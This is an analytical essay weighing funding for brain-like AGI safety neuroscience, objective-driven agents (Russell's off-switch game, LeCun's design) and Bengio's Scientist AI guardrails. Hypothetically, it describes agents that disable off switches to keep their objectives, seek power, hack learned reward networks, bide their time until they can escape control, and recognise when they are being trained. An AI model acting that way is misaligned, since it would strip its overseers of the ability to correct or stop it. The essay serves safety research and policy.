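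Byrnes therefore wants neuroscientists to work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce social motives before they work out how the cortex learns, ideally very long before. The first people able to build a brain-like AGI would then have some idea how to make it care about human beings, rather than having powerful learners that nobody knows how to motivate safely.

He thinks the field is working in the opposite order. By his account, almost all the best neuroscientists with a knack for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and look at the steering subsystem only where it connects directly to those regions. They study how a reward signal changes what the brain has learned, while he wants to know how the brain calculates the reward. This is his impression from reading the literature, and he gives no count of researchers or grants. He also expects the cortex to be the easier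 problem, because it is fairly uniform, while the hypothalamus has hundreds of circuits that each do something different.

The argument would be less urgent if researchers had plenty of time to study motives after the learning algorithm was discovered. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, superintelligence would be perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research away, and that training a human-level system would take about one gaming graphics card. AI 2027, a well-known forecast based on language models, puts the research needed in the millions of person-years. Byrnes bases his low numbers on his view of what the brain computes, and few AI safety researchers share his estimates. If researchers had ten years after the discovery instead of one, they could do much of the work on social motives with a working system to experiment on, and the order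 of discovery would matter less.

Byrnes also wants the cortex to be understood later because that would leave more time for work on alignment. He once wrote that delay might also let some other kind of AI arrive first, but that this did not push him much in either direction. This is a little surprising, because in *Foom & Doom 1* he expects the new paradigm to be far harder to align than language models. If so, a delay that let language models lead to advanced AI first should count as a benefit, unless one also believes, as he does, that they never will.

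Studying the steering subsystem also carries some risk. It contains the curiosity and attention drives that Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI needs to become intelligent, so working out how they operate in newborns might help people build powerful learners. He considers these drives fairly easy to engineer anyway. If he is right, studying them does little harm, but this is one of the less certain steps in the argument.

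It is also unclear how much safety the social instincts would provide, since people have them and have still started wars and run secret police forces. Marblestone warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence. Byrnes doesn't propose simply copying these instincts. He now gives high priority to what he calls reward function design, the study of what rewards to give a learning system, because he thinks reinforcement learning researchers have worked mostly on how to maximise a reward and much less on what the reward should be.

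### Mapping the brain's wiring

Connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect to each other, is a useful test of the argument because a wiring diagram covers both subsystems. Byrnes supports it, even though he wants to delay understanding the cortex.

Byrnes's reason is that what we can learn from wiring depends on the brain region. A wiring map of an adult cortex mostly shows what that animal learned during its life. In machine learning terms, it is a list of the trained network's weights, and the weights alone reveal rather little about the procedure that produced them. Neuroscientists already have a complete wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and an enormous literature on cortical structure, and Byrnes doubts that more wiring data would add much.

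In the hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, the rules are largely built into the wiring. Researchers have traced only the circuits that someone had a reason to fund. They know a lot about hunger, for example, because of obesity. Cheap wiring maps would show the remaining circuits, though researchers would still have to interpret them, run experiments and find out which chemical signals each neuron sends and receives. Byrnes would prefer human maps, because he suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. After talking to someone in the field, he thought it reasonable to hope for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s and whole human brains in the 2030s, if all went well.

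Mapping the hypothalamus is probably the strongest practical recommendation to come out of Byrnes's theory, because a funder could value the maps even if they thought he was wrong about thought assessors or about how soon brain-like AGI will arrive.

### Emulation and the danger of stopping halfway

Wiring maps also matter to people who want to copy a particular human brain into software, which is called whole brain emulation. The approach appeals to some people worried about AI because they could roughly predict how an emulation would behave. An emulation of a kind and sensible person would presumably be kind and sensible, at least at first, and nobody would have to write a reward function. Bostrom's 2002 exception for uploading rested on this kind of preference.

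The objection is that emulation research might lead to brain-like AGI before it leads to emulation. In working out how to simulate a brain, scientists would learn how its learning algorithms operate, and someone could use that knowledge to build a brain-like AGI without any particular person's character. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this kind of link technology coupling, meaning that work on one technology tends to bring about another. He added that emulation would not remove the need to deal with artificial superintelligence, because the emulations, or the people running them, would probably build it later. Byrnes says people worried about AI usually think that getting emulation first would be desirable but isn't realistic. An early example of this view is the report of a workshop linked to the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI.

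Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if brain emulation comes first, 20% if language models do and 50% if a brain-like AGI does. A grant that moves one percentage point of probability from language models to emulation lowers total risk by 0.1 points. If it also moves one point from language models to brain-like AGI, that adds 0.3 points. The grant lowers total risk only if it raises the chance of emulation more than three times as much as it raises the chance of brain-like AGI.

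Byrnes thinks the ratio is normally unfavourable. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he says that understanding the brain well enough to build a brain-like AGI is dramatically easier than understanding the brain. An engineer can replace a poorly understood part with an artificial one that does a similar job, whereas an emulation has to reproduce the original. Emulation might also require data that no wiring map contains, for example if some memories are stored in gene expression. An emulated mind might also adapt badly to life without the body it learned to control.

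Byrnes thinks connectomics could improve the odds for emulation. If scientists already had complete wiring maps of the human brain when they came to understand its algorithms, emulation might arrive only slightly after brain-like AGI. With very good secrecy and some luck, there might even be a few years in which only emulations existed. He puts little weight on this possibility, and he is pessimistic about attempts to simulate a brain from its wiring alone. Eon, a company he mentions, is trying to measure a connectome and simulate it. Byrnes supports the measurement but expects the simulation to run into trouble.

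### The case for continuing

George, one of the people Byrnes most wants to persuade, agrees with him about nearly all the science. He founded the AI company Numenta with Hawkins in 2005, co-founded another, Vicarious, in 2010 and moved to DeepMind in 2022. In a podcast interview he likened language models to airships, which did well in the early 1900s, and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers. Like Byrnes, he thinks the cortex runs one largely uniform algorithm and that this algorithm is the key to general intelligence. He wants to find it and to have the resulting machines serve people, and he expects AI to develop gradually enough for society to notice problems and adapt.

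Byrnes replied that he regards George as brilliant and well-meaning, and that he has no enthusiasm for government limits on large training runs. He wants George to work first on how to give brain-like AI decent motives, and only then on the cortical algorithm. He is sceptical of gradual adaptation because hardly anyone follows a new kind of AI while it is still worse than the existing kind. George's own papers are an example. Byrnes expects brain-like systems to be a couple of years from escaping human control, or possibly no time at all, when they start causing problems that everyone can see. The chips and software that companies built for language models would be ready for the new algorithm as soon as it worked.

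He also doubts that people could keep such systems as tools, and asks whether AGIs will eventually found and run almost all companies. Anyone who wants humans to stay in charge has to explain why nobody would let the machines run companies unsupervised when that made more money. A law against it would be easy to evade by having a human figurehead sign the papers.

Experience with language models gives George some support. The attack on Hugging Face was a serious failure but not a catastrophe, and investigators could study it. Byrnes would answer that a competent planner has reason to behave well until it can win, so the absence of small failures would be little evidence against a large one. George may be right about today's agents, which don't seem to wait, and Byrnes about systems that would.

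Hawkins has a simpler reason not to worry. He says that the cortex on its own has no goals, like a map, and that designers would have to go out of their way to add any. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex on its own. People want machines that do things, so they will attach a steering subsystem, and Hawkins has little to say about how they should design it. (Byrnes makes a related complaint about the objective in Yann LeCun's proposed design.)

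Marblestone draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same theory. Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that simple methods with a great deal of computing power beat hand-crafted ones, which he called the "bitter lesson", and by around 2020 many AI researchers had stopped looking to the brain for ideas. Marblestone thinks that they have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but know much less about what signals to train on, and that they can still learn a "sweet lesson" about those from the brain. He wants large brain-mapping projects and comparisons of steering circuits across species with different social instincts. Byrnes wants something similar, but Marblestone puts more weight on what neuroscience would gain and says less about the order in which discoveries are made.

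The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault and his colleagues take a broader approach in a 2024 roadmap on neuroscience for AI safety. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* summarises their case. Noise too faint for people to see can make an image classifier label a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave oven. Human vision is not fooled in this way, and if scientists knew why, they might be able to make AI systems equally robust. People can also work out what an ambiguous instruction means, and neuroscientists have spent decades learning to interpret tangled networks. Mineault and his colleagues favour "an all-of-the-above approach" to ambitious neuroscience.

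That would include much of the research Byrnes would like to postpone. Resistance to doctored images presumably depends largely on the visual cortex, and finding out how it works could well improve the performance of AI systems generally. Mineault and his colleagues expect companies to go on building agents whatever neuroscientists do, so they may see little added risk in their own work. But that reasoning is about the agents companies are building now. It doesn't show that brain research would have no effect on the arrival of a new paradigm.

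Finally, language models may make the question moot. Marblestone concedes that if large enough models don't need to keep learning, or to have an explicit world model built in, Byrnes's theory has little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes is confident that they will fall short. His test is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. METR's estimated time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol is far shorter than such a project, although such horizons were only a few minutes long not many years ago.

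A third possibility is that language models discover the cortical algorithm themselves. Byrnes doubts they will, and says he would be just as concerned about what happened afterwards. But if they could, the value of withholding research would change, because a system that could read everything neuroscientists have published might need only a few missing pieces. Results that seem harmless because no human has managed to combine them could suddenly become useful.

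### Withholding results

An individual scientist can decline to publish. At least one commenter on Byrnes's early posts did something similar, writing that the existing data might already be enough to describe the algorithm, but that it seemed wrong to pursue it before safety research was ready. Byrnes avoids arguing in detail about why language models will fall short, partly because a good argument would reveal what to build instead.

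How much withholding a result achieves depends on how soon somebody else would find it. If five groups are about equally close, one group's silence may delay the discovery by a few months, and the author gives up a career-making paper. If the insight is very unusual, silence may delay it by years. Scientists are bad at judging which case they are in, and the unilateralist's curse applies here too. Withholding is worth considering for the rare result that would make a learning algorithm work much better on a computer, but not for an ordinary paper on cortical anatomy.

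As a partial measure with fewer drawbacks, someone who thinks a particular architecture will matter can do safety research that assumes that architecture, without explaining why it would perform well.

Forcing scientists to hold back is hardly an option. In Byrnes's view, the dangerous work consists of researchers experimenting with small models and posting papers and code online, and he considers regulation of that so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He thinks campaigns to pause AI may backfire because they focus on language models. Researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can agree with the campaigners and present their own work as the safe alternative, often sincerely, using words like "controllability" and "robustness".

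### Redirecting grants

Funders have more latitude. The crudest rule, funding research on the hypothalamus and brainstem but not on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, would conflict with the theory behind it. Byrnes expects most thought assessors to be in and around the striatum, which belongs to the learning subsystem. A funder who avoided the striatum would therefore fund only part of the research needed to explain social motives.

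It would be better to judge projects by the questions they address. Byrnes wants researchers to answer questions like "How does the brain calculate this reward?", wherever in the brain the answer lies, and to delay work on questions like "What rule changes the connections in the cortex, and can we run it on a computer?" Reviewers could usually tell from a grant proposal which kind of question a project addresses, although a determined applicant could disguise one as the other.

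Adding funding would probably do more than withdrawing it. If a foundation refuses a good project on cortical learning, a technology company or a government agency may well pay for it instead. If Byrnes is right that few people study the steering subsystem with AI in mind, a modest grant there could fund work that nobody else would do. Doing nothing costs less still, and is reasonable for someone confident that language models will reach advanced AI first. For anyone who gives brain-like AGI even a one-in-ten chance of arriving first, doing nothing means accepting that researchers will probably understand cortical learning before the steering subsystem, because the cortex is uniform and learning algorithms are fashionable.

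### Medicine

Most people who fund neuroscience want treatments, and any policy that slowed those would be harmful and unpopular. Medical research can't be sorted by brain region. According to Chen and Macosko, the genetic risk for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder lies mainly in neurons of the cortex and striatum, while the drugs for these conditions act largely on dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, chemical signals that come from the steering subsystem. The newer obesity drugs, which show promise against addiction, affect cells in both parts of the brain. A ban on cortical research would harm people with schizophrenia and, because it would cover the hippocampus, people with Alzheimer's disease.

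Sorting research by the question it asks works somewhat better. A team looking for the genes behind schizophrenia, or counting the neurons lost in dementia, doesn't need to know the cortex's learning algorithm and is unlikely to stumble on it. This sorting doesn't work for research on memory and addiction, where scientists study how experience strengthens connections between neurons. A good account of that learning rule could help someone build a brain-like learner. A hospital researcher probably shouldn't withhold such a result because of what an AI company might do with it, unless it is one of the rare results that would obviously work on a computer.

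There is also a medical case for the research Byrnes wants more of. Many cell types in the steering subsystem are very rare, and Chen and Macosko point out that if a disease destroyed 30% of a population of a few thousand neurons, ordinary counting methods would be too noisy to detect the loss. Neurologists know about the loss of dopamine neurons in Parkinson's disease partly because those cells are pigmented and easy to see. Other brainstem diseases may have gone unnoticed. A foundation could fund the mapping of these regions to help patients, and get any AI benefit as well, without having to convince its medical advisers that brain-like AGI is coming.

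## Agents that pursue a written-down objective

None of the foundation's three applicants wants to build an explicit-utility agent, although AI researchers have traditionally pictured rational machines this way. Such an agent picks the action with the highest expected value of its objective, U. This design is attractive because engineers can read and edit U directly, whereas they have to infer a language model's goals from what it does and writes.

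The standard objection is that a slightly wrong objective, pursued competently, leads to bad outcomes. Suppose a delivery company tells such an agent to deliver as many parcels as possible tomorrow. One schedule delivers 1,000 parcels and lets the drivers take their rest breaks. Another delivers 1,040 and skips the breaks. U doesn't include breaks, so the agent picks the second schedule, and it would skip the breaks even to deliver one extra parcel. A weak planner might never find that schedule, but a strong one probably will, along with stranger ones that nobody at the company would have thought to forbid. The same omission therefore does more damage as the agent gets better at planning.

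An engineer who notices the missing rest breaks can add a term for them to the objective, but the agent has a reason to interfere. Suppose there is one chance in ten that a manager will see a schedule without breaks and switch the agent off, so that no parcels go out. The expected number of deliveries under that schedule falls to 936, and the agent now prefers the one with breaks. But if disabling the off switch would reduce deliveries by fewer than 40 parcels, the agent does better still by disabling it and skipping the breaks. It needs no survival instinct to reach this conclusion. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts the argument more briefly as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line repeated in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote.

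### An agent that is unsure what its owner wants

Russell's answer is that the agent should try to do what its owner wants, without fully knowing what that is, instead of being given a finished objective. The 2016 paper studies this idea in a small game. The agent has thought of an action and can act at once, bypassing the owner if necessary by disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the owner to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

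Suppose the delivery agent is considering moving all deliveries to the night, but doesn't know how much the owner minds waking her customers. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the plan being worth +10 to her and 0.2 to it being worth −20, while she knows which value is correct.

| The agent's choice | If the plan is worth +10 | If the plan is worth −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
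| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the owner | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Asking does best because the owner vetoes the plan in the one case where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the owner always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad. This is an instance of a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value.

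The agent has to treat the veto as evidence about what the owner wants. If lightning cut the power half the time, regardless of how good the plan was, waiting would be worth only 2, and the agent would do better to act at once.

### Mistaken owners and overconfident agents

Real owners make mistakes. If this one gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

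which beats acting at once as long as she errs less than a third of the time. That is a generous allowance for a question about night deliveries. It may not be for a question about the long-term effects of a new drug, which she might understand much less well than the agent does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

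The result also depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities it starts with. Suppose it gives the night plan a 0.98 chance of being worth +10. It then calculates that acting is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so it will act without asking if the owner errs more than about 4% of the time. If the right probability was 0.8 and she errs 5% of the time, asking would have been worth 7.4, but the agent acts without asking, which is worth only 4. An agent that is certain of the value will defer only to an owner who never errs, so the safeguard is weakest when the agent is confidently wrong and people most need it.

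For an agent whose beliefs form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives the gain from asking as

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how much more likely the owner is to approve an action as its value to her rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. The gain is large when the agent is unsure and the owner is discerning. It shrinks and can turn negative when the agent has a strong opinion and expects her to overrule it often.

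Designers can't solve this by making the agent as unsure as possible. An agent that knows nothing about its owner's wishes can't tell which actions are worth proposing, and the paper finds that uncertainty reduces the agent's usefulness more steeply as the number of options grows. The owner is also the agent's only source of information in the game. An agent that could read her email might prefer to disable the switch, read the email and then decide for itself.

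Later work has kept the main lesson but exposed more of its assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) analyses the case where the agent can't assume the human is rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first tells the agent something about her preferences, and the agent estimates the rest by machine learning. The paper proves that when the human is fallible, the agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. But the proof assumes that both sides know the same prior, which the paper acknowledges is unlikely in practice. These mathematical results all concern an agent that already wants to serve its owner, and they don't show engineers how to build one.

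### LeCun's design

The most prominent recent proposal for an agent with a built-in objective comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. He set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) while at Meta. He left in late 2025 and started AMI Labs to build systems of this general kind.

The agent plans in a loop. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores each one. The actor revises the sequence until it finds one with a low total cost, carries out the first action, and starts again. A cost is just a utility with the sign reversed. LeCun writes the cost of a state s as

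C(s) = Σ uᵢ · ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ · TCⱼ(s)

The ICᵢ are the intrinsic costs, which programmers fix in advance. For a robot they might include low battery, overheating or a person nearby in pain. The TCⱼ make up the critic, which learns from experience to predict future intrinsic costs, so the agent doesn't have to simulate everything to the end. LeCun thinks an objective is much easier to write than a complete set of behaviours, and more robust, because the agent can adapt when something unexpected happens. He also insists the intrinsic costs must never change, since otherwise the agent's behaviour could drift.

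He regards this as the safer kind of AI. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasted them with language models, which companies make safe by fine-tuning. AMI Labs promises agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails" but doesn't explain how anyone would specify the guardrails.

The 2022 design supports this claim less well than it might, because it adds its cost terms together. A gain on one term can then outweigh a violation of another. Suppose the delivery agent counts 1 for each undelivered parcel and 30 for skipping the breaks. If the schedule with breaks totals 50 and the one without totals 40, the agent still skips the breaks. Doubling the weight on breaks would fix this, but in LeCun's design only the terms are fixed. Another module, the configurator, sets their weights uᵢ and vⱼ and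 can change them from task to task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to build and train the configurator among the unsolved problems. A hard constraint, which discards any schedule without breaks before comparing totals, would be better, and AMI may have something like that in mind.

The agent also has a fast mode, in which a policy module goes straight from perception to action without using the world model or the cost. Engineers would train this module to copy the planner's choices, so that the agent doesn't have to plan every familiar task. A rule that the planner checks would affect fast actions only through that training, which is uncomfortably close to the fine-tuning LeCun criticises.

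### The missing cost function

Byrnes agrees with much of LeCun's picture of future AI, and his objection would still apply after these repairs. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), he points out that LeCun never says what code should go into the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper suggests ingredients such as hunger, pain, curiosity and pleasure in human company, in a few sentence fragments.

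Byrnes thinks that giving an AI drives like hunger, pain and curiosity would make it harder for people to control. An agent that dislikes a low battery, and suspects that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. Programmers could leave these drives out, but curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn at all. Even an ordinary goal like designing a better solar cell gives the agent similar reasons to seek power.

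The social drives are supposed to counteract this. Since LeCun doesn't specify them, Byrnes guesses at an implementation. People label video frames from the robot's camera according to whether someone nearby is happy, praising the robot or in pain. Engineers train a network to predict these ratings, then freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. A robot that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin might score very well, because they would be cheerful and thank it constantly. Or the robot might find that films with certain odd textures make the network give huge scores, and try to watch them forever. The critic adds a second problem. It has to judge plans unlike anything in its experience, and a strong planner will tend to find plans that the critic wrongly rates as excellent.

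One commenter replied that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's representation of a scene as input instead of raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might ease the first problem, but noted that people would then have to label internal states they can't interpret. He also asked how a fixed cost function could keep working as the world model learns and its representations change. This seems to me the hardest question for LeCun's insistence that the intrinsic cost be immutable. Another comment suggested slowing the world model's learning until people could keep up, perhaps so much that little changed in five years, which would be a serious drawback for a commercial product. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes other changes to the architecture in response to Byrnes.

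LeCun doesn't seem to have answered Byrnes directly, and his recent remarks are about a different problem. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he blamed this year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, on badly designed sandboxes, saying "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." That may be true, but it offers little reassurance about agents designed to do exactly what their objective specifies. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese finance site's report, he said in Seoul on 12 October that future objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before acting. He said this wouldn't be simple, but considered it an engineering problem. Byrnes could agree with that and still ask what the constraints should be.

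### Whether to favour these designs

Someone who wants AI development to move toward explicit objectives could follow LeCun or Russell, who recommend different things. LeCun's intrinsic cost is a fixed function that returns one number. His world model can represent uncertainty about what will happen, but the cost does not represent uncertainty about whether it is the right cost. In the off-switch game, an agent without that second kind of uncertainty overrules any fallible human. Programmers could add a cost for resisting shutdown, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to modify a utility function for this purpose produced, at best, an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. A funder persuaded by Russell's argument should therefore ask every applicant, whatever the architecture, how the system represents uncertainty about its own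 goals.

Separating the parts has some value. Byrnes told a sceptical commenter that it matters that the world model and the critic are two data structures, and that engineers know where each one is and how it changes, even if each is a mess of a trillion numbers. The commenter answered that planning and values could leak across the boundary anyway. Nobody can settle this yet, because no highly capable agent of this type exists to inspect. LeCun says AMI's systems won't arrive next year, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026).

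Two safety funders, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, have supported some of the theory, including the off-switch paper. A foundation has good reasons to hesitate before funding the agents themselves. LeCun calls designing and training the world model the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades, so a general grant would probably go mostly toward making the system more capable and leave the cost function vague. AMI also raised $1.03 billion in March, so another fifty million dollars would change little. It probably doesn't help that LeCun describes effective altruism, the movement behind some of the largest safety funders, as "super toxic".

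Research on what to put in the cost function would be much cheaper. The neuroscience laboratory could probably use the results too, because Byrnes treats LeCun's design and the brain as versions of the same kind of learner.

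## World models without goals of their own

The foundation's third applicant would build something like LeCun's world model but leave out the cost functions. Bengio and his collaborators call their version Scientist AI. One part proposes theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by combining the theories, giving more weight to those that fit the evidence better. In 2025 they proposed three uses for it: as a tool for human scientists, as a guardrail that checks what other AI agents propose to do, and as a research assistant for building smarter AI more safely. Most of their published mathematics concerns the guardrail.

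### Averaging over theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, require a theory to be precise enough to give every possible observation a probability. The system starts with a prior weight P(τ) for each theory τ. It multiplies that weight by the probability the theory gave to each observation z in the dataset D:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · Π P_τ(z)

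The symbol ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to one. To estimate the chance that an action a leads to some harm H, the system averages the theories' answers:

P(H | a, D) = Σ P(τ | D) · P(H | a, τ)

The guardrail blocks the action if this number exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an agent wants to install a software patch on a hospital's server, and three theories about the patch fit the evidence so far.

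| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch works as described | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| It clashes with an older program | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| It breaks the software that checks drug doses | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Average over all three | | | 0.0427 |

If the hospital sets the threshold at 0.01, the guardrail blocks the patch, even though about 94% of the estimated risk comes from a theory that is probably false. A system that used only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.001 and allow the patch.

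More evidence can lift the block. Suppose engineers install the patch on ten separate copies of the server and nothing goes wrong. That result had a probability of 0.6% under the third theory, so the theory's weight falls from 0.1 to about 0.0007. The average drops to about 0.003, and the guardrail allows the patch.

Averaging can go wrong when the correct theory is in the minority. The 2024 paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, exactly one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A safe approach could be to follow the most pessimistic member who is still credible. Bengio and colleagues count a theory as credible if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all likelier theories. In the hospital example, the three theories hold fractions of 1, 0.22 and 0.1. With α at 0.05, all three count and the estimate is 0.4. With α at 0.25, only the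 first counts and the patch is allowed.

They prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the pessimistic estimate never falls below the true risk. This holds only if the true theory is among the candidates. If its prior weight is one in a million, α has to be below that, and almost every theory then counts as credible, including some that predict disaster from any action.

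### What the experiments show

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a toy problem with ten slot machines that can explode. In each episode the agent chooses a machine up to 25 times. Each machine's average payout depends on a hidden rule, which the agent gradually infers from 1,024 possibilities. A payout above a fixed limit sets off an explosion and ends the episode, so seeking high payouts conflicts with safety.

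Over 10,000 episodes, the averaging guardrail prevented every explosion when its threshold was low enough. With a threshold of 0.1 there were many explosions, even when the researchers gave the guardrail the true rule, which it would not normally have, because an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of being blown up at least once. The pessimistic guardrail with a small α rejected nearly everything, so the agent survived but earned very little. With a large α it rarely rejected anything. At settings in between, it did about as well as simple averaging, so the proof didn't lead to a clear practical advantage.

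A computer can go through 1,024 theories one by one, but nobody can list all the theories that bear on a hospital's software. A real Scientist AI would therefore need a neural network to approximate the average over all of them. The published experiments with larger models don't test such a network.

LawZero, for example, reports that its researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, in one of two ways while the models processed a particular sentence. All the models could easily identify that sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Qwen3-32B was also better at naming the type of disturbance when the disturbance was stronger. Developers use one of the two types during training, so a model might be able to recognise when it is being trained. This is a reason to worry about language models, but it is weak evidence about whether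 Scientist AI would work.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports a more relevant test, which gave harm forecasts to language model agents and found mixed results. In one case, an agent was handling an appeal to restore a video that a platform had removed. The forecaster returned a risk of zero. The agent took this as confirmation that it had met all the procedural conditions, and went ahead with the action it had already chosen. A harm forecast doesn't establish whether an agent has permission to act, and an agent that treats a low number as approval may check less than it would have without the forecast.

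### Three pillars of agency

LawZero describes agency as having three pillars: affordances (the actions a system can take), goal-directedness and intelligence. Scientist AI limits affordances and goal-directedness while keeping as much intelligence as possible.

The designers limit the predictor's affordances so that it can do little besides return probabilities. It has no memory of earlier questions, so it can't easily carry out a plan over several answers.

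Limiting goal-directedness is harder. LawZero's main safeguard, which it calls consequence invariance, is to keep the effects of the predictor's answers out of its training. This rules out some practices that seem harmless. If developers saved ten versions of a predictor, deployed them all, and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often, they might select a version that made its forecasts come true by influencing events. Developers may add the outcomes to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

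The system can also show how it reached an answer. One component, the Explainer, proposes statements relevant to the question, and the predictor assigns them probabilities and averages over them. Because the statements affect the answer's probability, one that doesn't support the conclusion ought to raise the training error. Bengio and colleagues (2026) concede that the predictor might still have beliefs it can't express in words.

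The same paper tries to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its own guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit. The theorem says that

Pr(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

If all possible predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share.

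Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. For example, a guardrail might have to approve a hundred bad replies to each of a hundred chatbot users before their mental health was damaged. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards a predictor for causing anything.

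The chatbot figure is meant only as an illustration. The 10,000 mistakes may not be independent, because a predictor that never learned to recognise slow manipulation would make all of them for the same reason. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but nobody can calculate R or C. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by training many predictors and finding dangerous ones, but finding none would not prove the claim. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, though these would harm the chatbot's users just as much.

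### Gatekeepers with proofs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of designs that includes Bengio's. David Dalrymple works at ARIA, a British government research funder, and Bengio and Russell are among his co-authors. In these designs, a three-part gatekeeper stands between an AI system and the world. A world model describes what could follow from the system's actions. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks the actions against the specification and produces an auditable guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof. The AI system itself can remain a black box.

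They want guarantees because tests can miss failures, as when users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after OpenAI had evaluated it for months. They compare today's AI to bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade. Better theory has since helped engineers reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 (no model) to Level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world and the verifier needs no model. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is Level 1, learned theories of the kind Bengio wants are around Level 2, and models that human experts have fully audited are Level 3. A world model can also allow for people without predicting them. One could prove, for example, that a drug pump never delivers a lethal dose, whatever buttons a nurse presses and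 in whatever order.

A Scientist AI guardrail judges each action when an agent proposes it. *AI and World Models* (2026) contrasts this with a gatekeeper that proves an application safe when engineers build it. Ordinary software can check the proof and would reject any false step, so even a very capable and untrustworthy AI could write it. For the hospital, a proof that the patch can't alter the dose checker would be more reassuring than an estimate of 0.003. But both approaches depend on an accurate world model, and a proof based on a wrong model of the server wouldn't show that the patch is safe.

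Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model by noting that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If a model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, then a policy proven safe in the model over 500 steps is safe with a probability of at least 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. This bound accounts for errors in the model, but it weakens quickly as tasks get longer.

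They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is only partly convincing, because a burglar only has to predict one building on one night, while a security system has to protect every building every night. Their last reply seems stronger to me. Any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down where people can dispute them.

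### From predictor to agent

A few lines of code can automate the loop that turns a predictor into an agent. For each available action a, the code asks for

Q(goal | situation, do(a))

where do(a) means that someone deliberately takes the action. The code carries out the action with the highest probability, adds the result to the situation, and repeats. This is an explicit-utility agent with U set to 1 if the goal is achieved and 0 otherwise. Scientist AI supplies the world model, and the user supplies the objective. The loop would inherit the usual problems of such agents, including a reason to disable the off switch.

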